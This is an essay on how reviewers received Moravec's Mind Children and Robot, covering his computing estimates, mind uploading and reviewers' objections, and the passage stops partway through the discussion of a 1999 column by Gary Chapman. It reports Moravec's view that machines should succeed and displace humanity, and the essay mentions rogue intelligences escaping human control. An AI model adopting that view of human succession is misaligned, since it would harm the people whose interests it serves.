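# How reviewers, scientists and philosophers received Hans Moravec's Mind Children (1988) and Robot (1999)

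## The two books and the claims reviewers had to judge

Hans Moravec, born in 1948, is a roboticist who earned his doctorate at Stanford University and then joined the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He wrote two books for general readers about the future of machine intelligence, *Mind Children* (1988), subtitled *The Future of Robot and Human Intelligence*, and *Robot* (1999), subtitled *Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. In both, he predicted that robots would match humans within about fifty years and then succeed them as the leading form of life, and he thought people should welcome this. Scientists, philosophers, journalists and science-fiction writers argued over the books from 1986, when a publisher's reader reported on the first manuscript, until 2000.

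Moravec's argument began with his thesis at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which he was finishing in 1978, on a mobile robot that could see. Each glimpse through the robot's camera produced a million points. The computer needed seconds just to touch them all and hours to match the views from two eyes, while human vision does far more every tenth of a second. As Moravec (1998) recalled in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, the online preface to *Robot*, he concluded that humanlike performance needed about a million times more computer power. John McCarthy, the laboratory's founder, disagreed, holding that existing computers lacked only the right programs to be fully intelligent. Moravec, writing in the science fiction magazine *Analog* in 1978, made his case and added that a crash program might get there in ten years by wiring millions of microprocessors together. He allowed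 twenty years in later versions of the essay and forty in the book that grew out of it.

Harvard University Press published Moravec's *Mind Children* in October 1988, and by 1992 it was out in German, Spanish, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Much of the book is engineering forecast. In *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) first estimates the computing power of a brain, then sketches a general-purpose robot for factories and homes. He gives the robot the ability to learn and later to imagine, and only then asks how a living person might join the machines. The article ends with a civilization that spreads outward from the sun, "converting nonlife into mind".

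*Mind Children* also has a theory of why this should happen. People inherit both genes and culture. Culture grows much faster, but it has always needed human bodies to carry it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can do without those bodies. Moravec called this a genetic takeover. In the "postbiological" world he described, cultural change has "swept away" the human race, and its own machines have usurped its place.

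Oxford University Press dated *Robot* 1999, though reviews began in autumn 1998. An earlier manuscript, due from Bantam in 1994, had been cancelled. In the book's synopsis, Moravec presents it as an update and expansion of *Mind Children*. The first chapter is about people whose instincts suit a tribal village and who find modern life increasingly hard to learn. The second surveys existing robots. Chapters 3 and 4 cover computing power and the coming generations of machines, and chapter 5 covers the arrangements for people in an automated economy. In chapter 6 robots colonize space, and in chapter 7 a "Mind Fire" burns across the universe and physical law gives way to purposes and interpretations. Moravec conceded that the tools for seeing that far ahead were "totally inadequate".

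### Five claims

A reader can accept some of this and reject the rest, and many reviewers did. The claims come apart as follows.

The first claim is that the mind is a kind of computation. Philosophers call a firm version of this strong AI, the view that running the right program is enough to have a mind, whatever hardware runs it. Moravec's own premise, stated in his December 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, is slightly different. He assumed that a sufficiently sophisticated artificial system, such as an electronic one, can do what the human nervous system does. That is enough to argue that robots could take over everyone's job. But a machine might do everything a person does and have no inner life, so Moravec also needed strong AI to argue that people could regard robots as their children or move into them.

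The second claim is about when robots will reach "human equivalence", Moravec's term for the point at which a robot can do what a human being can do. According to the description in the Social Science Research Council's catalogue, which reads like the publisher's own, *Mind Children* (1988) predicts this within forty years. The description stresses that he meant perceiving and moving about as well as reasoning. According to its abstract, *Robot* (1999) predicts that machines will reach human level by 2040 and surpass it by 2050.

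The third claim is that a living person's mind can be moved into a machine and that the person will survive. Moravec called this transmigration or downloading; the usual word now is uploading.

The fourth claim is about robots succeeding humans. According to the synopsis of *Robot*, robots will push people out of their essential roles and then, "rather quickly, they could displace us from existence". People can probably arrange a comfortable retirement "before we fade away".

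The fifth claim is that succession is good and that nobody can stop it. Moravec considered intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms, because every step towards them is likely to benefit whoever builds, sells or uses the result. He thought succession good because he regarded the machines as progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". He thought people should help them and then "bow out when we can no longer contribute". The two parts of the claim are independent, because something inevitable can still be bad, and showing that manufacturers will find robots profitable at every stage gives nobody else a reason to welcome succession.

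Moravec did not always describe the fourth claim in the same way. He told *Wired* in 1995 that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents, according to a collection of predictions at Elon University. This is consistent with "displace us from existence" only if the robots count as us, and much of the disagreement about the books is over whether they should be counted that way.

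### The hardware estimate

The date rests on a calculation about the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Moravec chose it because neuroscientists understood it well and because robot-vision programs already did similar work, which allowed him to compare tissue with software. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on one small patch of the image, signalling a spot, a line or a movement, about ten times a second. A vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such report. So the retina's work comes to

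1,000,000 fibres × 10 reports a second × 100 instructions = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (MIPS are millions of instructions per second, the measure in both books). In the late 1980s that was roughly the power of a Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer.

The next step, from retina to brain, is much rougher. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but fills 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. In the article from *Mind Children*, Moravec chose "a compromise factor of 10,000", which gives ten trillion instructions a second. For *Robot* he scaled by volume alone, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second (Moravec, 1998, *Brains, Eyes and Computers*).

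| | *Mind Children* | *Robot* |
|---|---|---|
| Work of the retina, per second | 1 billion instructions | 1 billion instructions |
| Factor from retina to brain | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Work of the brain, per second | 10 trillion instructions | 100 trillion instructions |
| Machine that will match it | $10,000 computer | $1,000 computer |
| When | about forty years after 1988 | by about 2040 |

Moravec's later account of the change does not quite match the 1988 figure. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he remembered that figure as an extrapolation by neuron count. Neuron count alone would have given one trillion, a tenth of what he published, so the compromise in the 1989 article is the better record of what he did. With the same retina, the method can give any answer from one trillion to 100 trillion, depending on whether one scales by cells or by volume.

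Steady doubling in computing power greatly reduces the effect of a hundredfold uncertainty on a forecast's date. Moravec plotted the computing power that a dollar had bought since 1900 and found a thousandfold gain every twenty years. That is about ten doublings, so power per dollar was doubling about every two years. The typical desktop machine of the late 1980s fell short of the brain by a factor of about a million, a gap that would take twenty doublings, or forty years, to close. If the estimate of the brain's power were a hundred times too low, closing the gap would take fewer than seven further doublings, or some thirteen more years.

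By the time of *Robot*, computing power was growing faster. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) put the doubling time at two years up to the 1970s, eighteen months in the 1980s and one year in the 1990s. He put personal computers at just over 100 MIPS in 1997, so the gap to 100 million MIPS was again a factor of a million. That gap would close by about 2017 if power doubled every year, and by about 2037 if it doubled every two years. The date of 2040 was therefore cautious by his own latest figures, and in 2004 he gave about 2030 for the hardware alone.

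He offered one check on the number, a comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A general-purpose machine would need 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for a brain, to calculate chess moves as fast as Deep Blue did. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he took the match as support for his figure. The support is weak because nobody had independently measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov used.

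Moravec himself pointed out a more important limit of the estimate. Dividing 100 trillion instructions a second among 100 billion neurons gives each one 1,000. He judged that "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron", which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His figure was for efficient programs that do the job of whole assemblies of neurons without copying the individual cells. A robot could run on such programs, but it is less obvious that a particular person could, because the procedure he described for moving a mind begins with a close copy of living tissue.

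### The robot surgeon and pattern identity

The description of that procedure became the most notorious passage in *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote it in the second person, addressing a patient who is awake on the operating table with an anesthetized skull. The surgeon is a robot, and a computer as powerful as a brain, but with no program to run, stands next to the table.

The surgeon opens the skull and places a hand covered with microscopic instruments on the brain's surface. The instruments scan the first few millimetres of tissue, map its chemistry in three dimensions and detect the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a general understanding of how brains are built to write a program that models the top layer, then adjusts it until its signals match those of the real tissue almost perfectly. The patient then gets a button. While it is pressed, electrodes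 in the hand override the real layer and send the program's signals to the rest of the brain. The patient can switch back and forth and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the layer, which no longer affects anything, and moves its hand a fraction of a millimetre deeper.

The surgeon removes the brain layer by layer until the skull is empty, without the patient losing consciousness or even a train of thought. Then the surgeon lifts out its hand, and the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the patient looks out from a new body "of the style, color, and material of your choice".

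The story is persuasive because the person never seems to go out of existence. But if the program sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the tissue would have sent, the patient will report no difference when the button is pressed, even if the experience that went with the tissue has changed or disappeared. A successful test therefore shows only that the program does the same job as the tissue, which people who doubt strong AI will say they never disputed.

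In an earlier version, which Moravec published in a 1986 essay, the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons using tiny relays. The essay also listed other routes. A scanner might read the whole brain at once and build a new person "While-U-Wait". A computer worn like a pair of glasses might study its owner for a lifetime, learn to imitate them, and take over at death. Or a surgeon might cut the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain and route it through a computer, which would monitor the signals, learn to contribute its own, and gradually take over the work of the aging tissue. At most the last of these has the reassuring continuity of the surgeon's original procedure, so Moravec needed an argument that continuity of the body does not matter.

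Moravec contrasted two views of what a person is. On the "body identity" view, a person is the material of a particular body, so a copy is an impostor, however good, and a process that destroys the original kills the person. On the "pattern identity" view, the essence of a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body", and the underlying machinery is incidental. Moravec (1986) wrote in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." *Mind Children* repeats this statement.

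In the essay, Moravec tested this idea on a matter transmitter, a science-fiction device that scans a person, takes the body apart atom by atom, and sends instructions for building a duplicate elsewhere. A believer in body identity would say that the device kills the person, but Moravec held that the person survives because the pattern is preserved. If two receivers picked up the signal and two people stepped out, he said, both would be the original. He compared a person to a sentence, which remains one message however many books print it. Two running copies would begin to differ at once, though, and in time they would become two people. On this account, destroying one of them at the instant of arrival kills nobody, while destroying it after a year is murder, and Moravec admitted that he could draw no sharp line between the two cases. He thought a recent backup tape would save most of a person,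 and he attributed the remaining dread of death to an "evolutionary hangover" from a time when everyone existed in one copy.

The pattern view therefore makes survival a matter of degree, and Moravec followed it further than many of his readers may have wished. After the operation the patient can think a thousand times faster, run in several bodies, and merge memories with other people. In the long run, he wrote in *After Life*, "you will remember mostly other people's experiences", and the idea of a separate self will lose its present meaning. Moravec introduced the procedure as a way for "you and I, personally" to join the machines' future, but on his account little of the original person eventually remains.

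### Four generations, a long retirement and the Exes

Computing power sets only the pace of progress. For the software, Moravec proposed that engineers retrace the evolution of animals, starting with machines that see and move and leaving reasoning until last. In *Robot* this becomes a schedule of four generations of "universal robot", a decade for each, with the brainpower of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human being. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), an essay written between the two books, illustrates what each generation adds with the example of a robot making beef Stroganoff. The first generation follows a fixed program, and if it bangs its elbow on a cabinet, the owner must find it another place to work or ask the manufacturer for a fix. The second has something like pleasure and pain signals, so after enough bangs it learns to chop with the other hand. The third makes its mistakes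 in a simulation of the kitchen and then cooks correctly the first time. The fourth adds reasoning and has most of the abilities of a person.

Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first small chordates to something like a lizard, another 150 million to reach the mouse, 70 million more to reach the monkey and 50 million more to reach humans. Moravec expected robots to take a decade for each step, based on when he thought computers would be powerful enough to match each animal's brain. He thought the schedule "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

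Chapter 5 covers what people do all day after the fourth generation. The publisher's synopsis on the Blackwell's bookshop site describes a future of mass unemployment followed by comfort. Moravec's remedy, which he proposed to Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, was for the United States to support Social Security with taxes on companies, then lower the retirement age bracket by bracket until it reached birth. Moravec (1993) works this out at length in *The Age of Robots*, an essay that his website lists as related reading for *Robot*. In it, fully automated companies compete for human customers and pay taxes to human voters. Robots have no vote, and designers build them to enjoy their servitude. Each company's software contains a body of law, an elaborate descendant of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, that keeps the company honest. Its "police" clauses oblige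 law-abiding companies to suppress any that go wrong. People scatter from the cities into tribes of shared interest and live as comfortable idlers, rather like the citizens of a rich oil state.

Moravec would let people on Earth improve themselves within broad human bounds, but anyone who wanted to become a machine of unlimited power would have to give up the legal standing of a human being, along with their pension, vote and right to live on Earth. In return they would get a severance payment and the freedom of space. He called these emigrants "Exes". The term also covers ex-companies, the space divisions of firms that have failed on Earth, and he expected the two kinds to soon become indistinguishable. The Exes are the "wild" intelligences to whom the future belongs, according to the synopsis of *Robot*. An Ex that falls behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and Moravec thought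 this might be the routine fate of humans who left Earth too late.

### Five kinds of objection

Critical reviewers objected to Moravec on different grounds, and one review could raise several. The examples in the table are invented and do not come from any reviewer.

| Objection | What the reviewer claims | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Nobody can make such machines, or put minds in machines, either at all or by the route Moravec describes | "No program will ever understand a joke, however fast it runs." |
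| Timeline | They may be possible, but they will not arrive by his dates | "Robot butlers may come, but my grandchildren will still wash their own dishes." |
| Survival | A copied or transferred mind would not be the original person | "Whoever wakes up in the steel body will have my memories, and I will be dead." |
| Desirability | Succession would be a loss even if it went just as he described | "A galaxy of brilliant machines with no people in it is nothing to look forward to." |
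| Danger | Machines might harm people, or escape their control, in ways nobody chose | "One mistake in the police robots' software and the long retirement will be short." |

Objections about desirability and danger are the easiest to confuse, since both express alarm at the same future. One way to separate them is to imagine that everything goes to plan, with robots that treat people well, pensions that are paid reliably, and the last humans dying old and content while their mechanical heirs fill the galaxy. A reviewer who finds that future undesirable would still be appalled, but one who objected only to the danger would have no objection left, and might even support succession and simply want stronger safeguards.

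A critic who thinks the computer beside the operating table would contain no mind is objecting to feasibility rather than survival, because he denies that the machine could think. A critic who raises the survival objection accepts that somebody would wake up in the new body and denies only that it would be the patient. People who fully accept strong AI can therefore raise this objection, and by 1986 Moravec had heard it from critics who did not dispute that the transfer could work or how it would look from outside.

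Danger was the only objection Moravec had already partly conceded. In *The Age of Robots* he allowed that a mishap, an unforeseen interaction or malice might occasionally produce a "rogue robot or corporation", far cleverer than any human and with nasty aims. He also allowed that transformed humans left free on Earth might trample the planet, deliberately or by accident. His answers were the police clauses and the banishment of the Exes.

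## Newspapers, magazines and the book trade

Reviewers for the general press disagreed about what Moravec had forecast. Kirkus Reviews (1988), a magazine that reviews new books early for librarians and booksellers, wrote in September that in *Mind Children* "the robots won't take over". Five weeks later Noel Perrin, who taught at Dartmouth College, wrote in the *Washington Post* that robots would take over the Earth and then the universe.

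### Two summaries of *Mind Children*

In *Anything We Can Do They Can Do Better*, Perrin (1988) quoted Moravec's sentence about robots who go off to seek their fortunes while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He summarized Moravec as believing that only sentimental fools will try to resist the robots' takeover, and that they will fail because even a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot".

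The Kirkus reviewer wrote that Moravec "opts for symbiosis", with examples such as robot proxies that let people work at a distance, computer glasses that keep the wearer from getting lost, equipment for sharing a distant traveller's sensations, and "some sort of immortality" through robotic copies of human minds. Moravec did describe all of these, but the reviewer seems to have mistaken the parts of the book in which people use machines, or become them, for the whole. A more charitable reader might say that robots are humanity's children, as Moravec sometimes did, and that no outsider has therefore taken over. Still, a librarian who read only Kirkus would not have learned that Moravec expected biological human beings to disappear. The reviewer raised no objection to the book, describing "sci-fi fun and games" and calling Moravec the kind of talent the field needs.

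In the *Washington Post*, Perrin called *Mind Children* "downright sensational" and guessed that it was the most lurid book Harvard University Press had ever published. Holt (1998) repeated this guess as a flat statement by the *Post*'s reviewer in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, a review of *Robot*.

But Perrin did not want his readers to laugh at the book. He reviewed it together with *Inside the Robot Kingdom*, a study of Japanese robots by the business journalist Frederik Schodt, and used Schodt's reporting as evidence for Moravec. The Japanese company Fanuc let a factory run through the night with nobody in it. The Kajima Corporation had built a robot that did the work of three plasterers, and did it more accurately. Semiconductor makers were replacing people with robots because people shed hair and skin into the product. Perrin admitted that a plastering robot under human supervision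 is a long way from one that rules the universe. He told sceptics that they could stay sceptical, but should remember that computers had become a million times more powerful in forty years while human beings had not changed. He wrote that "skepticism may come a little harder" after the next millionfold increase.

That last argument is Moravec's own. The Japanese factories are separate evidence, but they support less than Perrin wanted, because engineers can arrange a factory to suit its robots. Moravec spent much of his opening chapter on how badly robots cope with places not arranged for them.

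Perrin criticized the prose as too technical and meandering for lay readers. He did not say whether he would welcome the future he summarized. He described a takeover but did not warn of robots malfunctioning or turning on people, and he did not mention mind transfer.

### Waldrop's two questions

M. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science* who had written his own book on artificial intelligence, reviewed *Mind Children* for the *New York Times*. His review, *The Souls of the New Machines* (Waldrop 1989), opened with a theory that life began on crystals of clay. The crystals gave small carbon-based molecules a surface on which to gather and link up, until the larger molecules that resulted could reproduce without the clay. Waldrop asked whether biological life might now be in the position of the clay. The comparison clearly explains what Moravec meant by a genetic takeover, but it is less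 useful for judging whether one would be good, because clay, unlike people, could not be harmed by being replaced.

Waldrop enjoyed the wilder inventions. He described the "robot bush", a rod about a yard long with two arms that branch into smaller and smaller fingers, ending in about a trillion microscopic tips. These could repair a machine or a living body almost instantly. But he wrote that science fiction is fun too, and that because Moravec wanted readers to take his book as a realistic sketch of the near future, they were entitled to answers to two questions.

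One question was whether such robots are possible at all. Waldrop thought Moravec was at his best here, and that his survey of sensors, grippers and mechanical legs was worth the price of the book. But he wanted an argument about consciousness. Moravec's thesis presumes that advanced robots will be conscious in the way people are, because otherwise, Waldrop asked, "how could they become our heirs?" Yet Moravec said little more than that consciousness would be "emergent" in complex systems. Waldrop believed that thought is a form of information processing and accepted the premise himself, but he complained that Moravec had not defended it, though it was disputed and his conclusion depended on it.

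Waldrop thought Moravec faltered on whether anyone should want the future he described. Moravec never doubted that what can be done will be done, and he argued that economic competition would force nations to develop robots as fast as they could. He said very little about how humanlike robots would affect employment or, more important to Waldrop, people's "sense of purpose and dignity". He barely mentioned war, although the military had always been a major force behind robotics research. Waldrop thought near-human machines might first appear as robot soldiers and fighter planes.

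Waldrop said that Moravec had not faced the possibility that succession would be a loss, but did not say that it would be one. This weaker charge is harder to answer, because Moravec could not meet it by showing that his robots would work. The remark about soldiers is an ordinary warning about machines that kill because their owners built them to, rather than machines that do harm nobody intended. Waldrop conceded that his doubts might make no difference in the long run. He thought the vision important and worth taking seriously, and so regretted that the book came "perilously close" to uncritical enthusiasm.

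### Leithauser on pain, death and art

A week later the *New Yorker* published *No Loyalty to DNA*, a much longer review by the poet and novelist Brad Leithauser (1989). The title came from a remark Moravec had made about himself. Leithauser admired the book, which he called "tonic" and found thought-provoking on every page. But he also noticed in it the cheerfulness common in popular books about fast-moving technology, and a belief that technology would save people from technology, which Moravec disavowed but kept returning to.

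The early chapters won Leithauser over. In them, Moravec explained why a robot learns to play expert chess more easily than it learns to move the pieces. Brains have had a billion years of practice at seeing and moving, and deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent layer on top. Leithauser came away thinking that an autonomous robot was almost impossible to build, but also that a man so sober about the difficulties deserved respect when he turned to outlandish predictions. Moravec's candour about how hard it is for a robot to cross a room is a reason to trust him, but also a reason to doubt that forty or fifty years will be enough. Leithauser did not raise this doubt or dispute the dates.

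Leithauser's first serious criticism was that Moravec came to use the words "pleasure" and "pain" as if they meant the same thing for robots as for people. Moravec proposed software that would receive two kinds of messages from the rest of the robot, and said he would call those reporting success "pleasure" and those reporting trouble "pain". He defined them by their effects, with pain tending to interrupt whatever the robot is doing and pleasure making it more likely to continue. He then dropped the quotation marks, and was soon describing a large, dangerous robot that receives a pain signal whenever it detects a human being and so becomes "shy" of people. Leithauser thought Moravec had assumed that the mind is a kind of machine that other machines can duplicate, and so had avoided the central dispute in artificial intelligence. He allowed that Moravec might be right and that most experts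 in the field would probably side with him, but he thought it unwise to skip the argument, and referred readers who wanted it to *The Artificial Intelligence Debate*, a collection edited by Stephen Graubard.

The missing quotation marks do not affect the engineering, since a robot that backs away from people when a certain signal rises is safer whether or not it feels anything. They do matter to the parts of Moravec's case that depend on strong AI. Leithauser blurred this point somewhat when he described the dispute as being over whether any "area of human activity" is permanently closed to machines, because a robot could master every human activity and still feel nothing when its pain signal rose.

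For the rest of the review, Leithauser accepted for the sake of argument that minds can be duplicated. He was dazzled by the numbers, especially Moravec's suggestion of future machines with 10^30 times the power of a human mind, and he wondered how anyone could deny such a machine a rich inner life. He conceded too much here, because someone who doubts that running a program produces experience has no reason to change their mind if the program runs faster.

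He then described the robot surgeon's operation, comparing the patient's button to the switch in an audio shop that lets a customer hear two amplifiers without interrupting the music. His objection assumes that the transfer works, and he did not ask whether the patient would survive.

Leithauser thought the usual comparison with Frankenstein was wrong for this book. He preferred Robert Louis Stevenson's Dr. Jekyll, who feels that he is two people bound together and imagines how much easier life would be if each had his own body. Moravec's prologue had called people "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture" and looked forward to thought freed from a mortal body. Jekyll is destroyed when he gets his wish, and Leithauser suspected that Moravec's separation would also end in destruction because, he wrote, on the day "man makes himself immortal he makes himself extinct".

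The paradox rests on the idea that knowing they will die shapes what people hope for, what they fear and what they think worth doing. It shapes them so thoroughly that someone who could not die would no longer be recognizable as a human being. Leithauser inverted a line from the poet Swinburne, that every man is mortal "but not man", meaning that individuals die while the species goes on. In Moravec's world each person would live on, but the species whose expectations fit a life of seventy years would vanish.

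This objection is unusual because better technology cannot answer it. Even a perfect copy, made painlessly and without interrupting the patient's train of thought, would bring about the outcome Leithauser feared. He also did not need to deny pattern identity, because a patient who woke up in the new body as exactly the same person would still live from then on without the limit that had formed them.

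Moravec could have accepted nearly all of Leithauser's argument from mortality, since he expected both the human race and the separate self to disappear. They disagreed about whether this was a loss, which the argument does not settle by itself. "Human" can mean a member of the species or a creature with a certain way of living, and showing that this way of living would end does not show that its replacement would be worse. A child who grows up also leaves behind a way of living, and few people call that extinction. Leithauser himself wrote only that the change Moravec described "may be" extinction. It is also uncertain how immortal Moravec's people would be, since their safety depended on backup copies stored in several places, and they might still have much to fear.

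Leithauser's strongest reason for calling the change a loss concerned art. He imagined someone listening to Hamlet wonder about death, looking at a Japanese print of rice harvesters, or reading *Gilgamesh*, the ancient Mesopotamian epic. Leithauser thought that people can connect with works from such distant times and places because they share the makers' helplessness in the face of death. Immortal people would lose that common ground. He had no doubt that their own art would be extraordinary, but it would be in what amounted to a new language, and much of what people now revere "would suffer in translation".

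The claim is plausible for *Hamlet* and *Gilgamesh*, which are about death. It is weaker for the rice harvesters, since an immortal might enjoy their colours. People also enjoy art that grew out of beliefs they do not hold, as an atheist may love a Bach mass, so a shared condition helps appreciation but is not always necessary. Even so, the passage identifies a particular loss that succession might bring, which Waldrop's phrase about purpose and dignity did not.

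Leithauser did not mock anyone's wish to live. From *The Tomorrow Makers*, Grant Fjermedal's book about artificial intelligence researchers, he cited the sad case of a scientist who told Fjermedal he feared he belonged to the last generation to die. Moravec offered consolation even to him, imagining a computer made from a neutron star that could simulate the whole surface of the Earth atom by atom and run history backwards, so that people of the future could visit the dead or bring them out into robot bodies. Leithauser replied in his closing sentence that this leaves the reader to wonder what people would give up if they never lost anything.

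Leithauser mentioned an "instinctive unease" that many people feel about machines and quoted Emerson's remark that machinery is aggressive, but he did not warn that robots might attack anyone or escape control. He wished Moravec had written more about psychology. He thought people might get used to living with intelligent machines but would give up the belief that human beings are special only "at great cost".

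The online shop Fishpond displays Leithauser's praise of a "tonic book" and Waldrop's praise of a comprehensive and readable survey, but leaves out the reviewers' objections.

### The trade welcomes *Robot*

*Robot* received more attention, partly because Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and Neil Gershenfeld's *When Things Start to Think* appeared within a few months of it. The philosopher Colin McGinn reviewed all three books in the *New York Times* on 3 January (McGinn 1999, *Hello, HAL*). On Moravec's website, *Book Reviews of Mind Children* lists three reviews and *Book Reviews of ROBOT* lists eighteen, including one in the *Washington Post* of 8 November 1998 and one in the *Houston Chronicle* of 17 January 1999. The lists are incomplete, omitting, for example, the 1988 Kirkus notice and a sceptical column in the *Los Angeles Times*.

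The book-trade magazine Publishers Weekly (1998) called *Robot* a "remarkable report" and suggested that Moravec might have seen further into some aspects of the future than anyone else. The reviewer wrote that robots would do all essential manufacturing and food production, which would push people into "greater leisure and the sharing of wealth". The reviewer ended the account of the robots' expansion into space by remarking that they "may turn away from us in behavior and motive", but presented this as a twist in a science-fiction plot rather than a warning.

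Kirkus Reviews (1998) reported the conclusion of Robot correctly, ten years after telling its readers that the robots would not take over. It described a long and graceful retirement for the human race "before the machines replace us entirely". The reviewer added that Moravec "sees no problem with that", without judging his view. The reviewer's only hint of an objection was that Moravec's optimism "may seem facile", which the reviewer immediately withdrew because Moravec had given so much support for it. He cited robots that already delivered meals in hospitals and a car that drove from Washington to San Diego in 1995 with its human designer in control for less than two per cent of the time. The reviewer especially recommended the book to people "fearful of unchecked scientific progress", apparently to reassure them.

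In *Booklist*, the American Library Association's review magazine, Gilbert Taylor (1998) called the book enthusiastic and "reasonably argued" and expected it to captivate futurists. He described the Exes colonizing space in a Darwinian struggle while the Earth remained a nature refuge, and he raised no objection and mentioned no danger.

The dates of two of these notices are uncertain. Moravec's copies date the Publishers Weekly notice 5 October and the Kirkus notice 15 October, but the Publishers Weekly website gives 30 November and the Kirkus website gives the issue of 1 October. Trade reviewers write a paragraph or two to help people decide what to stock. They have little room to argue with an author, so if they don't mention danger, that is weak evidence that they saw none.

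### Celebrating redundancy

Charles Platt's review in *Wired*, *Redundancy Has Its Virtues* (1998), was as enthusiastic as those in the book trade. It called *Robot* a "dramatic, awe-inspiring prophecy" and began with the end of work. Moravec argued that nobody had jobs before agriculture and industry, and that smart machines would abolish them again within a few decades, starting with household chores and going on to programming and management. Platt told readers that they would enjoy this because humans evolved as hunter-gatherers, so idleness is part of their heritage.

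If this is right, people can be happy without jobs, but they would still need an income, because hunter-gatherers found their own food, whereas an unemployed programmer has to buy it. Moravec proposed to provide that income by taxing robot companies, but Platt left this out.

Platt knew that some readers had found *Mind Children* far-fetched "or even repugnant". He replied that its pictures of machines reworking biology were beginning to seem commonplace, which he took as a measure of Moravec's skill as a futurist. But repetition can make an idea commonplace without any progress in robotics. Platt also wrote that by 2100 "rogue intelligences" would take drastic measures to increase their processing power, perhaps computing with particles smaller than any now known. He expressed no alarm about them, and was interested instead in the possibility that they could run simulations of the twentieth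 century and that his readers might be living in one.

The Canadian writer Christopher Dewdney, who had written a book about the coming "transhuman era", explained the economics more fully in *We, robots?* (Dewdney, 1999), published in the *Globe and Mail*. He reported Moravec's prediction that capitalism would end within a century by its own logic. Once companies run without human beings, those that pay owners will fail because rivals can spend that money on competing. He also described Moravec's plan to tax the surviving companies and pay everyone a pension. Dewdney had looked forward to *Robot* after *Mind Children* and was "not disappointed".

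Only the amount of government troubled Dewdney. For a while he feared that "Moravec the libertarian" had given way to "Moravec the authoritarian", but he decided that his worry had been premature when he realized that all the rules were ways to get superintelligent machines off the Earth and into space, where they could compete, evolve and absorb one another freely. Moravec had devised the rules partly to protect people from machines and from transformed human beings, but Dewdney's concern was that they might hold the machines back. He quoted without complaint Moravec's advice that people should bow out when they can no longer contribute.

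Dewdney also wrote that people who deny that future robots are conscious would be Luddites, and he called their denial a "misperception". He pointed to Garry Kasparov, who felt that he had faced an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue even though the machine's makers insisted that it was only calculating very fast. Kasparov's impression shows that a machine can play as if it had a mind, but Dewdney's review gives no argument that it would really have one, which is what Waldrop and Leithauser had asked for.

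### Walker and the trash

Walker (1999), *Emptying the Trash*, in the weekly *New York Press*, was the only review of *Robot* to make mind transfer its main subject. Christine Walker began, "I will live human and die human." With some irony, she then presented Moravec's case that if atoms are all there is, consciousness does not belong only to living things, and that if imagination is trying out an action before performing it, a computer simulation does the same. She thought his 1988 forecasts had "held up pretty well", since personal computers now outperformed the mainframes of about 1980 and could recognize printed and spoken language, and experimental robots were already navigating hallways and highways.

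Walker took the details of the surgery from Moravec's article in *Truth Journal*, which described the procedure as a way to keep up with superintelligent machines instead of being left out of everything interesting. She found it "a bit grisly", but she objected mainly to his reassurance that future minds would preserve human beings inside vast simulations as "valued houseguests". She asked why such minds would bother. She pointed out that she had consulted neither an amoeba nor a chimpanzee when writing her article, though she may be descended from something like an amoeba. She added that home computers already empty their trash at the click of a key, and that she expected the superminds to be far more efficient.

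The numbers Walker quoted gave Moravec a partial reply. He thought that 10^28 bits would hold the existing population of the world, and that simulated humans would occupy a tiny fraction of the space available, so a mind would gain almost nothing by deleting them. But Walker had asked for a reason to keep them, and having enough storage does not provide one. Her comparison with the amoeba is not quite fair, because biologists take a great interest in amoebas, although few people would feel safe if their survival depended on that kind of interest.

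She doubted that a person transferred into a computer would last, though she granted for the sake of argument that the transfer works and did not dispute that the person inside the computer is the original. Her objection is closer to one about danger than to one about feasibility or survival, because a later machine might erase someone who accepted the operation on Moravec's promise of a secure future, a harm that neither the patient nor the surgeon chose.

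At the end, Walker wrote that by about 2100 rogue intelligences would be redesigning themselves at will, and human beings would have a hard time competing. She compared the builders of such machines with J. Robert Oppenheimer, Richard Feynman and the other physicists at Los Alamos, who made the first atomic bomb knowing that their work might destroy mankind. She concluded that roboticists would not stop, because creation "makes us feel like gods", but she did not conclude that they should stop or that governments should regulate them.

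### Whether anyone will build them, and whether anyone must

Less than a month later, Gary Chapman also made the comparison with nuclear weapons in the *Los Angeles Times*, but drew a different lesson from it. Chapman, who directed a research project at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote his column of 15 March 1999 after a symposium at Indiana University called "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?", where more than 300 people filled the auditorium. *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* (Chapman, 1999) discussed Moravec, Kurzweil and Gershenfeld together and was the most sceptical of the reviews in the general press. The Los Angeles Times Syndicate also distributed the column, and a copy dated 21 March, *When humans are obsolete* (Miller, 1999), carries another journalist's byline.

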